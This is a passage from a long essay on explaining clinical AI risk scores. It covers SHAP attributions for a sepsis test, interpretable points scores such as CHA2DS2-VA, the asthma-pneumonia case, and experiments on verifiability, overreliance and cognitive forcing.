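In practice, developers take shortcuts. With 22 inputs there are more than four million possible groups and over a billion trillion orders, so the ImmunoScore software estimates each share from 100 rounds of random sampling. The formula also needs the model's average output when some inputs are unknown, but most models cannot run with arbitrary inputs missing. A common solution, which Lundberg and Lee describe as an optional assumption, is to treat the inputs as independent and fill in the missing ones with other patients' values. For the patient on the sample screen, the procedure could combine their upper blood pressure reading of 77 with someone else's lower reading of 90. The model's output for this impossible combination would then go into the average.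 Other attribution methods make other choices and can produce a different list for the same score.

### Three models with the same list

Even exact shares can mislead an operator who does arithmetic with them. Suppose a model gives a risk of 50% to patients with both finding A and finding B, and 10% to all other patients. A patient has both findings, and the baseline, for simplicity, is a patient with neither.

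If A is added first, the risk stays at 10%, and adding B then raises it to 50%, so A gets nothing and B gets 40 points. If B is added first, A gets the 40 points. Each input averages 20 points, and adding both shares to the starting 10% gives 50%. The formula gives the same answer. With two inputs, both weights are ½, so A's share is ½ × (10 − 10) + ½ × (50 − 10) = 20.

Now the nurse discovers that A was a recording error. Her list gives A 20 points, so she may subtract 20 from 50 and conclude that the risk is 30%. But the model's output for a patient with B alone is 10%. If she calls the doctor at 20% or more, she will make a call that the corrected score would not have prompted.

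She could also be wrong in the other direction, because very different models can produce this list.

| How the model uses A and B | Neither | A only | B only | Both | Share of A | Share of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both needed to raise the risk | 10% | 10% | 10% | 50% | 20 points | 20 points |
| Each adds a fixed amount | 10% | 30% | 30% | 50% | 20 points | 20 points |
| Either one is sufficient | 10% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 20 points | 20 points |

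Once the nurse has removed A, the correct figure is the one under "B only", which is 10%, 30% or 50% depending on the model, although all three models give the same list of main inputs. Subtracting A's contribution works only if each finding adds a fixed amount. If either finding is sufficient on its own, she would lower her estimate to 30% even though the patient's score had not changed.

The shares also depend on the baseline. If half of all patients have A and half have B, independently of each other, the average output of the model that needs both findings is 20%. Learning that a patient has A raises it to 30%, and learning that he also has B raises it to 50%. A adds 10 points when it comes first and 20 when it comes second, so each finding now gets 15 points instead of 20, although only the comparison group has changed. Subtracting 15 points to predict the output without A still gives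 the wrong answer.

The list was still useful to the nurse because it led her to check A and find the error. She should next correct the entry and have the model calculate a new score.

### Credit is not cause

A SHAP list divides the gap between one patient's output and the baseline among the model's inputs. It does not predict the result of changing an input or identify causes. In the Mayo Clinic data, 30% of admitted patients had arrived by ambulance, compared with 11% of those sent home, and how patients arrived was among the model's more influential inputs. Sending an ambulance for a man who could have come by car might well raise his score without making him any sicker.

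People are unlikely to make that mistake about ambulances, but the German interviews show that it is much easier to make with blood values. One cardiologist thought the "what if" table showed which treatments to use to lower the patient's risk. Another feared that it might lead someone to give a transfusion to raise the patient's haemoglobin, which would be the wrong step. A third participant pointed out that doctors cannot directly change NT-proBNP. Unlike a SHAP chart, the table does show what the model's output would be if a value were different, but a lower output does not necessarily mean that the patient's risk has fallen.

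The name of one version of the method, "interventional" SHAP, adds to the confusion because it sounds as though it concerns the effects of treatment. The intervention only changes the numbers that go into the model, without anything being done to the patient.

### Whether clinicians can read the shares

Clinicians can learn to read a SHAP display, at least in the basic sense of interpreting its values correctly. Watson, Staples and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability of an FDA-authorized AI/ML sepsis diagnostic tool improved by SHAP values*, showed the ImmunoScore screen to 15 nurses and 15 "providers" (doctors and others who direct treatment). Each completed eight assessments based on real patients' data and saw the screen both with and without interventional SHAP values. They interpreted the values correctly in 235 of 240 assessments, or 98%. In all 240, they reported that the values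 helped them understand how the algorithm reached its result, and all 30 preferred the screen with the values.

That result is much better than the German cardiologists' confusion would suggest. The display may explain the difference, since the ImmunoScore screen separates the inputs that raise the risk from those that lower it, whereas the cardiologists had trouble with the chart's axis labels and units. The questions may also explain it, since a clinician can say correctly that breathing rate raised a score more than temperature did and still go wrong by subtracting A's 20 points.

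The study's main outcomes were correct interpretation and the clinicians' own reports of better understanding. Neither outcome measures whether they made better decisions, noticed faulty entries or rejected wrong scores. The reports are also hard to interpret because they were unanimous, so we cannot use them to tell clinicians who understood a great deal from those who merely felt better informed. Several members of the study team work for Prenosis, as was the case with the validation studies.

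In its order classifying the ImmunoScore, the FDA (2024) named overreliance and incorrect interpretation as two errors users might make. It required evidence that the intended users can operate such a device safely and interpret its results correctly. The study of 30 clinicians provides evidence about interpretation but does not settle whether users would over-rely on the device. The order also requires manufacturers to describe a device's inputs, report its validation results and list situations in which it may perform less well, but it does not require feature attribution.

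Research on sepsis in intensive care has the same gap on a larger scale. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction in Intensive Care Unit Sepsis*, a systematic review from 2026, found 64 studies that reported an explanation method, most often SHAP. The studies usually ranked inputs across all patients, which doesn't help a nurse caring for one patient, and few connected the explanations to treatment decisions or to what clinicians did. Experiments that measured the effect of explanations on decisions have had mixed results.

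### Inputs, shares and combinations

The view is appealing partly because people confuse three kinds of knowledge. Someone who claims to know what went into a score may know which inputs the model has, how much each contributed in this case, or how the model combines them.

Learning which inputs a model has takes little effort and is surprisingly useful. With that knowledge alone, a nurse can notice that a score leaves out a relative's remark, or a doctor can suspect that steroids have distorted a score. Several benefits that people credit to SHAP require only knowing the inputs.

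Knowing how much each input contributed in a particular case mainly saves time, because a busy person can see which of 22 or 66 inputs to check first. If a fast pulse contributed most to the score of the man with the painful hip, and pain turned out to explain the pulse, the nurse could not tell from the pulse's share how far his score should fall.

Whether the main inputs are enough depends on how the model combines them. A clinician could recite the ImmunoScore's 22 inputs and read each one's share correctly but still be unable to work out the score, because it comes from 1,000 decision trees. "What if" tables give a partial answer, but six of the 15 German participants at first mistook the rows for successive measurements of one patient, and seven found the table slow or complicated to read. Tonekaboni and colleagues had already judged such explanations unsuitable for intensive care when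 a clinician has very little time to act.

If an entry is wrong, the nurse can correct it and run the model again, but she cannot do that with a test result that does not exist yet. To find out whether a normal blood count would bring the man's score of 38 below the alert level, she needs either software that calculates the possibilities or a rule simple enough to work through herself.

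## The view that the operator should be able to follow the whole rule

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks decisions with serious consequences should rely on rules that people can read. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she criticises building a model nobody can follow and then adding an explanation, and wants developers to build a readable model from the start.

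Rudin says that added explanations "must be wrong". If an explanation matched the model in every case, it could replace the model. One that agrees with the model for 90% of patients is wrong about the other 10%, and the operator can't tell which group her patient is in.

An explanation can also reproduce a model's outputs for the wrong reasons. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica built a simple model that imitated COMPAS and used race as an input, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend on age and criminal history, which are correlated with race, rather than on race itself.

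Rudin's claim that explanations "must be wrong" doesn't hold for every kind of explanation. An explanation can be incomplete without being false, and SHAP shares do add up to the model's exact output. Rudin's related complaint, that explanations often leave out too much to be useful, is harder to answer. A nurse who could read the rule would know how the score changes when she corrects an entry, which she can't learn from a SHAP list.

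Rudin also thinks a readable rule makes it easier to add information the model lacks. COMPAS doesn't account for how serious the current crime is, and judges are supposed to allow for that themselves. Rudin suspects many don't know this. They could learn it from a list of inputs, but they would still have to guess how far to adjust the score. If they could also see how many points each prior offence adds, they would at least have something to compare the current crime with.

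### Adding up a stroke score

Doctors use a points score called CHA2DS2-VA for patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause blood clots and strokes. The score helps them decide who should take anticoagulants, which prevent clots but can cause bleeding. The whole scoring rule fits in a small table.

| Finding | Points |
|---|---|
| Heart failure | 1 |
| High blood pressure (hypertension) | 1 |
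| Age 75 or over | 2 |
| Diabetes | 1 |
| Previous stroke, mini-stroke or clot | 2 |
| Disease of the arteries, such as a past heart attack | 1 |
| Age 65 to 74 | 1 |

A 76-year-old man with hypertension and diabetes scores 2 + 1 + 1 = 4. The 2024 European guidelines recommend anticoagulants for patients with 2 points or more. If his hypertension was recorded by mistake, the doctor can subtract a point and get the correct score, 3, because each finding always adds the same number of points. She can also see something she could not learn from a list of the main inputs, which is that no correction to the other entries would change the recommendation, because his age alone gives him 2 points.

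However, the amount of risk that each point adds can vary. In a re-arrest prediction score that Rudin reproduces, going from 0 points to 1 raises the estimated risk from 26.9% to 50%, while going from 3 to 4 raises it only from 88.1% to 95.3%. The doctor therefore needs a table that converts points to risk, preferably one based on recent patients.

The rule also doesn't show her where the points came from. She can see that being over 75 counts twice as much as diabetes, but not whether it should. *FasterRisk* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) reports that people have typically created risk scores either without data or by rounding the weights of a statistical model, and that neither method reliably produces good scores.

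A doctor who knows every point of the CHA2DS2VASc score still cannot learn from it how well it works. *Refining the CHA2DS2VASc risk stratification scheme* tested the score on British records, including those of 126,428 patients who were not taking anticoagulants. The score's C-statistic, which can be read like an AUC, ranged from 0.62 to 0.71 over the years, so it ranks patients in the right order only about two times in three.

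### An argument over one point

The earlier version of the score, CHA2DS2-VASc, gave women an extra point because studies from the early 2000s had found that they had more strokes. That difference has since shrunk. *Comparing CHA2DS2-VA and CHA2DS2-VASc scores for stroke risk stratification* followed 144,879 Finnish patients who developed atrial fibrillation between 2007 and 2018. CHA2DS2-VASc classified patients better in the early years but had lost most of its advantage by the end.

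In 2024 the European Society of Cardiology recommended the version of the score that leaves out sex. *Stroke prevention in atrial fibrillation*, a review of the evidence, explains that the society was concerned that including sex complicated decisions and did not adequately account for non-binary and transgender patients. The recommendation rests on expert consensus, and the review defends including sex because women's risk is higher even after allowing for other factors. In the British study, the two versions predicted about equally well, but among patients with 2 or more points on the new score, women still had more strokes than men.

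Another objection comes from *Clinical implications of the recalibrated CHA₂DS₂-VA score for women after ischemic stroke*. Among patients with atrial fibrillation who had a stroke, 11 of 81 women would have scored 1 or less on the new version of the score, below the level at which the guidelines recommend treatment, compared with 1 of 80 men. But everyone in the study had already had a stroke, so the study cannot show how many low-scoring women will go on to have one.

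A doctor who disagrees with the change can see exactly how it affects her patient and can add the point back. With a closed commercial model, she might know that sex was an input, but she would need the company's help to find out how the score would change without it. Even with the open rule, it took national records to settle the argument, and a doctor who read "female sex, 1 point" in 2015 could not have told from the rule that the point was losing its value.

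### Asthma and pneumonia

The best-known case for readable models comes from a mid-1990s project to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that a neural network made the most accurate predictions. On one set of patients, its AUC was 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each input a fixed weight. The project also tested a program that learned if-then rules, one of which was that a history of asthma lowered a patient's risk of death.

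The people building the models noticed this. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (2017), Caruana recalls that nobody needed a medical background to question the rule, and that the team asked the doctors about it at the next project meeting. The doctors thought the pattern was probably real. People with asthma tend to seek help early when they have trouble breathing, and hospitals usually admitted them, often straight to intensive care. Because of this treatment, they died less often than other patients. If a hospital had used the prediction to send them home, they would have lost the care that had lowered their risk.

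The team could have retrained the neural network to correct for asthma, but they decided not to use it because it might have learned other dangerous patterns that nobody could see, perhaps about pregnant women. They chose logistic regression instead. That model had also learned that asthma lowered the risk, but they could fix that by changing one weight.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues used data on 14,199 of these patients to build a generalized additive model, which has a separate curve for each input, such as age, and adds up the patient's risk from each one. Theirs also included terms for ten pairs of inputs. It showed the asthma pattern again, along with a lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, which the original project had missed. The researchers suspected the same cause and could remove or redraw those curves. The curve for heart rate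 also looked odd, and they found that the data recorded a rate of zero for 91% of patients, which meant that it was normal or hadn't been measured.

This is good evidence that readable models help the people who build and check them, but weaker evidence that they help operators. The modellers had time to study the whole rule and could consult doctors before it affected any patients. They also found the rule in a different model from the one they hoped to use. A hospital might get some of the same benefit by training a readable model on the same data as a complex one and checking it for strange patterns, though the team only inferred that the neural network had learned the asthma rule too.

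To see the danger in the rule, a nurse would have to know how the hospital planned to use the score as well as what was in it. Caruana points out that an insurer forecasting deaths would be right to count asthma as lowering the risk, since the patients would get their usual treatment. The rule was dangerous only because the hospital meant to use it to decide who got that treatment.

### What readable models cost in accuracy

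Rudin calls it a myth that a readable model must be less accurate than a complex one. Her claim is strongest for data in which each input already has a clear meaning, such as age or blood pressure. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed set of data. Being able to interpret the results and correct the data improved the predictions more than changing the algorithm did.

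She also compares COMPAS, which uses more than 130 items, with a list of three rules that an algorithm found. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. The two had similar error rates on data from Broward County, Florida.

Rudin suggests that this might happen often because a limited amount of data usually fits many models about equally well, and the more of them there are, the more likely it is that one is simple. But this also means that a readable model may be only one of several plausible ones. In *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020) found that different ways of training additive models can produce equally accurate models that contradict each other. An operator who understood one of these models perfectly would still not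 know whether it described her patients correctly. Chang, Tan and colleagues also found that models with very few inputs can miss patterns and be unfair to rare groups.

A recent sepsis study seems at first to support Rudin. In *Improved Interpretability Without Performance Reduction in a Sepsis Prediction Risk Score*, Kotter, Abdelrahman and colleagues (2025) trained a logistic regression on hospital records from Utah and turned it into a points score. They divided each weight by the smallest one, rounded the results and scaled them to lie between −5 and 5. With the cut-off set to catch 90% of cases, 5.1% of alerts were correct for both the regression and the points score.

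However, the researchers had set up the test data so that 5% of cases had sepsis. Flagging everyone would therefore have been right 5% of the time, and two models that barely improve on that are bound to look alike. Two older points scores did better, at 5.3% and 6.7%. Logistic regression is also already fairly readable, so the study gives little evidence of what a hospital would lose by giving up a truly complex model.

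*Dynamic Prediction of Emergency Department Admissions Using Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compared models that used data from emergency patients' first two hours to predict which of them would be admitted. An additive model's AUC was within 0.004 of a complex model's, but logistic regression's was far lower than both, at 0.742.

*Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) compared six scores that warn of deterioration on hospital wards, using 362,926 stays at seven sites in the Yale New Haven system. eCART, a complex model, performed best. NEWS, a points score that nurses can add up by hand, did much worse than eCART but better than Epic's proprietary Deterioration Index, which had an AUC of 0.808.

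| Prediction | Readable model | AUC | Complex model | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death from pneumonia | Additive model | 0.858 | Boosted trees | 0.849 |
| Return to hospital within 30 days | Additive model | 0.783 | Boosted trees | 0.784 |
| Admission from the emergency department | Additive model | 0.817 | Boosted trees | 0.821 |
| Deterioration on a ward | NEWS points score | 0.829 | eCART | 0.895 |

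The first two rows come from Caruana and colleagues. In the first three rows, the readable model loses almost no accuracy, but no nurse could work it out at the bedside. The pneumonia model has 56 parts and the one for return to hospital has more than 4,000, so Caruana and colleagues showed only the six that contributed most for each patient. An operator who sees those six still has only a list of main inputs, although each entry is now a real part of the calculation.

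NEWS is the only model in the table that an operator could follow in full, and it has the largest gap. At a cut-off where each score caught about half of the deteriorations, 17.3% of eCART's alerts were right, compared with 9.5% for NEWS. Counted by hospital stay, eCART would have raised alerts for 41,540 fewer patients while missing 66 more who deteriorated. Part of the gap may come from eCART's use of laboratory results, which NEWS does not use, rather than from its complexity. *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5* (2025) shows that Edelson and Churpek also helped to develop eCART. Even so, a ward that insisted on a score its nurses could add up would probably have more false alarms.

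Research by Rudin's own group also found that points scores can be less accurate than more complex models. In *Fast and Interpretable Mortality Risk Scores for Critical Care Patients* (2023), scores with at most 82 parameters predicted deaths in intensive care better than existing severity scores, but the most accurate models were random forests with about a million parameters.

The poor result for Epic's index supports Rudin's proposal that anyone who introduces a black-box model should have to report how accurate a readable one would be. Hospitals could then see how much accuracy, if any, the added complexity gained. Rudin admits that building the readable model takes effort. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) found that no readable method was consistently best across 79 classification datasets, so a developer may have to try several.

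A short list of conditions doesn't work for images, because a single pixel means nothing on its own. Free text has the same difficulty, since the meaning of a word in a nurse's note depends on the words around it. For images, Rudin describes neural networks that compare parts of a picture with parts of training examples. Such a network classifies a bird as a sparrow because its head and throat resemble those of known sparrows. These networks were about as accurate as the ones they were based on. The operator can see which parts the network matched, but she can't check the learned measure of similarity by eye.

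### People who saw the rule and missed the mistake

Even if a readable model is as accurate as an opaque one, it helps an operator only if she uses the rule to spot bad outputs. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. Some saw its full formula and others saw only its prediction. The model used either two or eight inputs, but its predictions were the same in all groups for almost every apartment, so any difference in behaviour had to come from the display.

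The two-input formula added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the formula were better at guessing what the model would predict. But on ordinary apartments, they followed the model no more closely than people who were told the model had eight inputs and weren't shown a formula. On average, people would have done better to accept the predictions unchanged.

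The last apartment in the test had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms, which made the prediction far too high. People who could see the formula stayed closer to this bad prediction than people who couldn't. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices closer to the national average, had the same result. In both experiments, people who saw the formula with eight inputs made the largest errors on ordinary apartments.

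In the third experiment, about 1,000 people wrote down their own estimates for all the apartments before they saw the model. This time, seeing the formula made no difference to how well they corrected the model's mistakes. The researchers suspected that the numbers on the screen had distracted people from the odd layout in the earlier experiments. To test this, they showed some of the 800 people in the fourth experiment a message saying that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the message, people who saw the formula again did worse. People who got the message corrected the model about equally well whether or not they saw the formula, and better than those who didn't get it.

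Defenders of readable models can fairly reply that the participants were members of the public using one kind of formula for a task that put nobody at risk. A doctor who has used the same stroke score for years may not find it distracting. The experiments also compared ways of displaying a model, not simple models with complex ones. A hospital could choose a readable model, let its specialists inspect the rule and show nurses only the total.

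Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues give another reason for transparency. They knew which apartments the model would misprice because they had read its formula and seen how much a bathroom added to the estimate. The participants could see the same formula, but they were busy estimating prices and had no particular reason to look for its weak spots. A nurse with a patient waiting is in a similar position. A warning that the apartment was unusual helped the participants, but it had to be written by someone who had studied the formula beforehand.

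## The view that the operator needs a way to check the answer

Unlike the formula, which described the model, the message that helped people in the apartment experiments described the apartment. Some researchers think this difference matters generally, because an operator mainly needs help judging whether the answer is right, and an account of the model often doesn't provide it. On this view, the nurse needs a way to find out whether the man with the painful hip has an infection, and knowing why the model gave him a score of 38 matters only if it helps her do that.

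*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets a person verify the AI's answer. In the paper's example, an AI answers that a maze has a route to the exit. Without an explanation, a person has to take the answer on trust or solve the maze herself. If the AI also draws the route, she can trace it in seconds, and she has to solve the maze herself only if the route runs through a wall.

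Advice that people can check is useful even when it is usually wrong. Suppose an AI identifies only 10% of images correctly, but people can tell at once which answers are correct. Someone who gets 80% right alone can accept the AI's answer for that 10% and get 80% of the rest right, for 82% overall.

Whether an explanation lets the operator check an answer depends more on the question than on the explanation's format. A highlighted sentence from a trusted source is enough to check where Albert Einstein was born, but highlighted words of praise are not enough to check whether a film review is positive, because the reviewer may go on to call the film terrible. A list of the inputs behind a risk score is more like the highlighted praise, since it doesn't show whether the score is right.

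On this view, whether an explanation is faithful hardly matters for a single decision. A route that reaches the exit is good even if the AI found its answer some other way. A perfectly faithful SHAP list can still leave the nurse unable to tell infection from pain. Fok and Weld accept that faithful explanations help people who debug or audit models.

An explanation can expose a mistake by being absurd, as when a model diagnoses lung cancer from a mark outside the lung. Fok and Weld think this seldom helps, because models often go wrong for reasons that look sensible. A model can also be right when its explanation is bad, and then the operator may reject a correct answer. Even if she rightly rejects a wrong answer, she still has to solve the problem herself.

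Fok and Weld support the theory with a table of 29 tasks from published experiments. They judged that the explanation let people verify the answer in five of the tasks, and in all five, people working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. In 21 of the other 24 tasks, including the apartment price task and one from a study of sepsis treatment, the combination did not outperform both. In the remaining three it did, but it also did so when people saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. However, Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves when the results were already known, so the table illustrates the theory more than it tests it. Beating both the person and the AI is also a high standard, and a display could prevent many errors without meeting it.

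### Evidence for and against each possibility

Miller (2023) argues in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* that systems should stop giving verdicts in many important decisions. He imagines two friends who give advice, Bluster and Prudence. Bluster always says which decision is right and defends it. Prudence asks what you are planning and gives you the evidence for and against it. When Miller asked an audience of more than 100 people which they would prefer, only three chose Bluster, though that doesn't show which friend's advice leads to better decisions.

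Miller argues that a doctor given an ordinary explanation tries to work out what caused the AI's diagnosis. He would rather she try to work out what caused the patient's symptoms. In his example, a tool for skin lesions narrows seven possible diagnoses to three, and the doctor chooses which to examine. For basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, the tool lists the lesion's position, colour, scarring and occasional bleeding as evidence in favour, and its asymmetric shape, itching and recent change of colour as evidence against.

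Miller cites a study of trainee anaesthetists in which the best decisions came from those who formed an early idea and then looked for evidence against it. Trainees who fixed on one idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did not do much better. A system that gives only reasons for its own answer does not help an operator look for evidence against it.

One way to produce such evidence is to calculate a "weight of evidence" for each finding, which is the logarithm of its likelihood ratio. Suppose 60% of patients with an infection have a fast pulse, compared with 30% of patients without an infection. The ratio is 2, and its base-2 logarithm is +1. Suppose also that 40% of patients with an infection have no fever, compared with 80% of the others. That ratio is 0.5, so the finding's weight is −1. For the man with the hip, the two findings would cancel out if they are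 independent.

In *Towards the New XAI*, Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) tested a system that used weights of evidence. Its users made more accurate decisions and relied less on the AI than people who received either a recommendation or an explanation without a recommendation. However, they under-relied slightly more than the people who received a recommendation.

This would be hard to add to an existing sepsis alert. The nurse is choosing between infection, pain and perhaps dehydration, but the developers trained the model to recognise only sepsis. It can list findings that raise or lower the risk of sepsis, much as a SHAP display does, but it can't provide evidence about pain. A hospital would also need a model of the other possibilities.

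Miller admits that people who ignore explanations may ignore evidence as well, and that weighing evidence takes more effort than reading a recommendation. He recommends the approach for infrequent decisions where someone is accountable and has time to explore. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a clinical case study, similarly notes that decision makers may prefer a simple recommendation because it is easier.

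### Why people skip explanations

Checking an answer takes effort, and people may reasonably decide the effort isn't worthwhile. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, suspect that this is why many earlier experiments found no benefit from explanations. If an AI answers a question about a passage of text, for instance, reading its explanation may take as much effort as reading the passage.

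Five experiments with 731 people recruited online tested the idea. In most of the experiments, people decided which of four exits a maze led to, with advice from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. People working alone in pilot tests were right about 84% of the time. Some participants saw only the AI's answer, while others also saw its route as a highlighted line. Whenever the AI was wrong, the line went through a wall.

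In the first experiment, the highlighted line had no clear effect on overreliance in mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25 squares. In mazes of 50 by 50, people who saw the line followed wrong advice less often and got more answers right. The second experiment replaced the line with written directions such as "left, up, right". People who got the directions followed wrong advice more often than people who saw the line, and about as often as people with no explanation. The directions described the same route but took more work to check.

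In a small exploratory experiment, the line turned blue after it crossed a wall, which made the mistakes obvious. The 15 people who saw this version never followed wrong advice. In another experiment, raising the bonus for a correct answer from 1 cent to 50 cents also reduced overreliance. The last experiment measured how much pay people would give up to get an explanation. Out of a possible 100 credits, they gave up about 17 more for help with a medium maze than with an easy one, and about 19 more for a highlighted line than for written directions.

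These results are good evidence that overreliance is partly a response to effort and reward, not just a fixed habit of trusting machines. They are weaker evidence about risk scores, because each wrong answer in the experiments came with a visible fault. Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that SHAP gives only a rough idea of what influenced an output and doesn't necessarily show whether the output is true.

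Their findings suggest an easy way to improve an alert. Showing the man's last few pulse readings and temperatures beside the score would save the nurse from searching the chart for them, and would probably do more to make her check the score than a fuller explanation of the model.

### Making people think first

Designers can also make it harder to accept an answer without thinking. Medicine already does this with tools such as checklists and diagnostic time-outs, which psychologists call cognitive forcing functions. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three such functions on 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrate with a similar-tasting one that had less. A simulated AI suggested replacements, but for a quarter of the meals it picked the wrong ingredient to remove.

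Some people saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to answer first and could then change their answer, or wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or click a button to see it. The results for these three methods did not differ significantly, so the table combines them.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Made to think first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient to remove, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
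| Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Thinking first prevented some of the damage from bad suggestions, but people with no AI still did much better on those meals. Thinking first also made people less accurate when the AI was right, which the table only partly shows. Accuracy across all meals barely changed, so people must have lost roughly as much on the good suggestions as they gained on the bad ones. Based on the figures, their accuracy on meals with good suggestions fell from about 72% to about 67%.

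The 30-second wait would add six minutes over the 12 scored meals. People rated the systems that made them think as more complex, at 2.95 on a five-point scale compared with 2.64. They also trusted these systems slightly less and were slightly less keen to use them, but neither difference was significant. But people who liked and trusted a system more tended to do worse when its suggestions were wrong, so a hospital that chose a design by asking staff which they liked could easily pick the wrong one.

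Buçinca and colleagues worried that the methods would mainly help people who enjoy demanding mental work. Among those people, the share who got the whole replacement right despite a bad suggestion rose from 2% to 11%. Among the others, it rose from 3% to 6%, which could have been chance. But both groups improved about equally at choosing which ingredient to remove.

A gentler method is to leave the explanation unfinished so that the person must complete the reasoning. De Jong, Paananen and Tag (2025) tried this in two experiments, in which people looked for the shortest path through a network or corrected spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced overreliance on wrong suggestions, although performance varied with the difficulty of the task and how much people enjoyed demanding thought. In both tasks, a person who completed the reasoning could immediately confirm the answer.

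Answering first would suit a test a doctor orders, such as the Sepsis ImmunoScore. The doctor needs her own estimate anyway to use the likelihood ratio, and she could write it down before she sees the result. Answering first is less suited to an alert, because a nurse who receives one already knows that the score is high. The hospital could show the nurse the patient's readings first and reveal the score after she answers, but then it would be interrupting her without telling her why.

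### Evidence, explanations and probabilities compared

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with university students. In the first, 27 students tried to work out the missing panel in visual patterns. They got 37% right alone and 50% right once they saw the AI's answer. Adding an explanation, in words or as a heat map, left accuracy at 49% but made the students more confident.

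The second experiment used similar puzzles, and the third used logic questions from the American law school admission test. Each group had 20 students, and the AI was right on six of the ten questions. The table shows how often students accepted its correct answers, and how often they replaced its wrong answers with the right ones.

| Task | Shown with the AI's answer | Accepted when right | Corrected when wrong |
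|---|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles | AI's written explanation | 84% | 16% |
| Visual puzzles | Probability of each option | 76% | 38% |
| Logic questions | Nothing | 63% | 28% |
| Logic questions | AI's written explanation | 89% | 48% |
| Logic questions | Expert's written explanation | 68% | 36% |
| Logic questions | Probability of each option | 55% | 35% |

The AI's written explanations clearly helped with the logic questions. Students who saw them got 72.5% right, compared with 48.5% for those who saw only the answer. They also did better than the AI, which got 60%, but no group worked without the AI, so it is unclear whether they would have done as well alone. On the visual puzzles, written explanations had the lowest rate of corrections and probabilities had the highest, but the differences between displays were not statistically significant.

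Part of the reason may be that a student can compare a written argument with a written question line by line, but has to translate the argument into shapes to check it against a visual puzzle. That would fit Fok and Weld's theory. But the experts' explanations were also in words and helped much less, so being able to check the argument can't be the only reason. Cohen and colleagues also used different AI models for the two tasks, and the model in the logic experiment often gave very high probabilities to wrong answers, so its probabilities were a poor warning of mistakes.

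In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to assess an AI's verdicts on eight factual claims, such as whether a windmill can ever produce as much energy as it took to build. Everyone could open two documents that the AI had used. Some people also saw a written explanation of the verdict or of the AI's uncertainty.

People accepted 73% of the correct verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones, and the type of explanation made no significant difference. They reported using the documents in 68% of their decisions, more than any other information. About two-thirds opened both documents for every claim. In earlier studies that linked to outside sources, people followed the links only 10–28% of the time. Warren and colleagues think it helped that the documents were in the same window, which fits the maze results on effort. But because every group had the documents,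 the study cannot show how much they reduced overreliance.

People were less likely to open all the documents if they had a written explanation. They also tended to find evidence with statistics more credible, even though they didn't know its source. Operators may therefore need to check the evidence too.

Results elsewhere are just as mixed. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments and counted seven in which an intervention improved appropriate reliance, five in which it made appropriate reliance worse and six with no clear effect. Twenty of the experiments used novices, who may have been less able than professionals to check an answer.

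### When the answer lies in the future

A person can check a route through a maze immediately by tracing it, but has to wait until next month to check a prediction about next month. Chance also affects outcomes. Two patients with identical records will get the same score, but one may develop sepsis while the other does not. If the nurse acts on both alerts, one response will look right in hindsight and the other wrong, although she had no way to tell the patients apart.

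For this reason, Fok and Weld would judge her strategy rather than each outcome. She should follow the model when she can expect it to do better than she would. They compare her to an experienced photographer who usually lets the camera set the exposure but overrides it in snow, where the automatic setting is often wrong.

How much an operator can check depends on whether the outcome has already begun. An infection that will lead to sepsis in four hours is usually present now and may have left signs. Clinicians who used TREWS could verify alerts at the bedside partly because the system sent them only after a sign of organ dysfunction appeared. When a doctor uses a points score to estimate a patient's risk of stroke over the coming years, the stroke has not begun, so the doctor can't look for signs of it.

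The nurse can still recheck the inputs, such as the man's pulse, but the prediction can be wrong even when they are right. She learns more from signs that the model doesn't use. She can look at the wound if he has one, ask his wife how long he has been confused, and see whether his pulse slows once his pain is under control. If it stays fast, pain is a less likely explanation. This is close to what Miller recommends, although the nurse has to think of the possible explanations herself. Waiting for the painkiller to work also takes time that matters if he has an infection.

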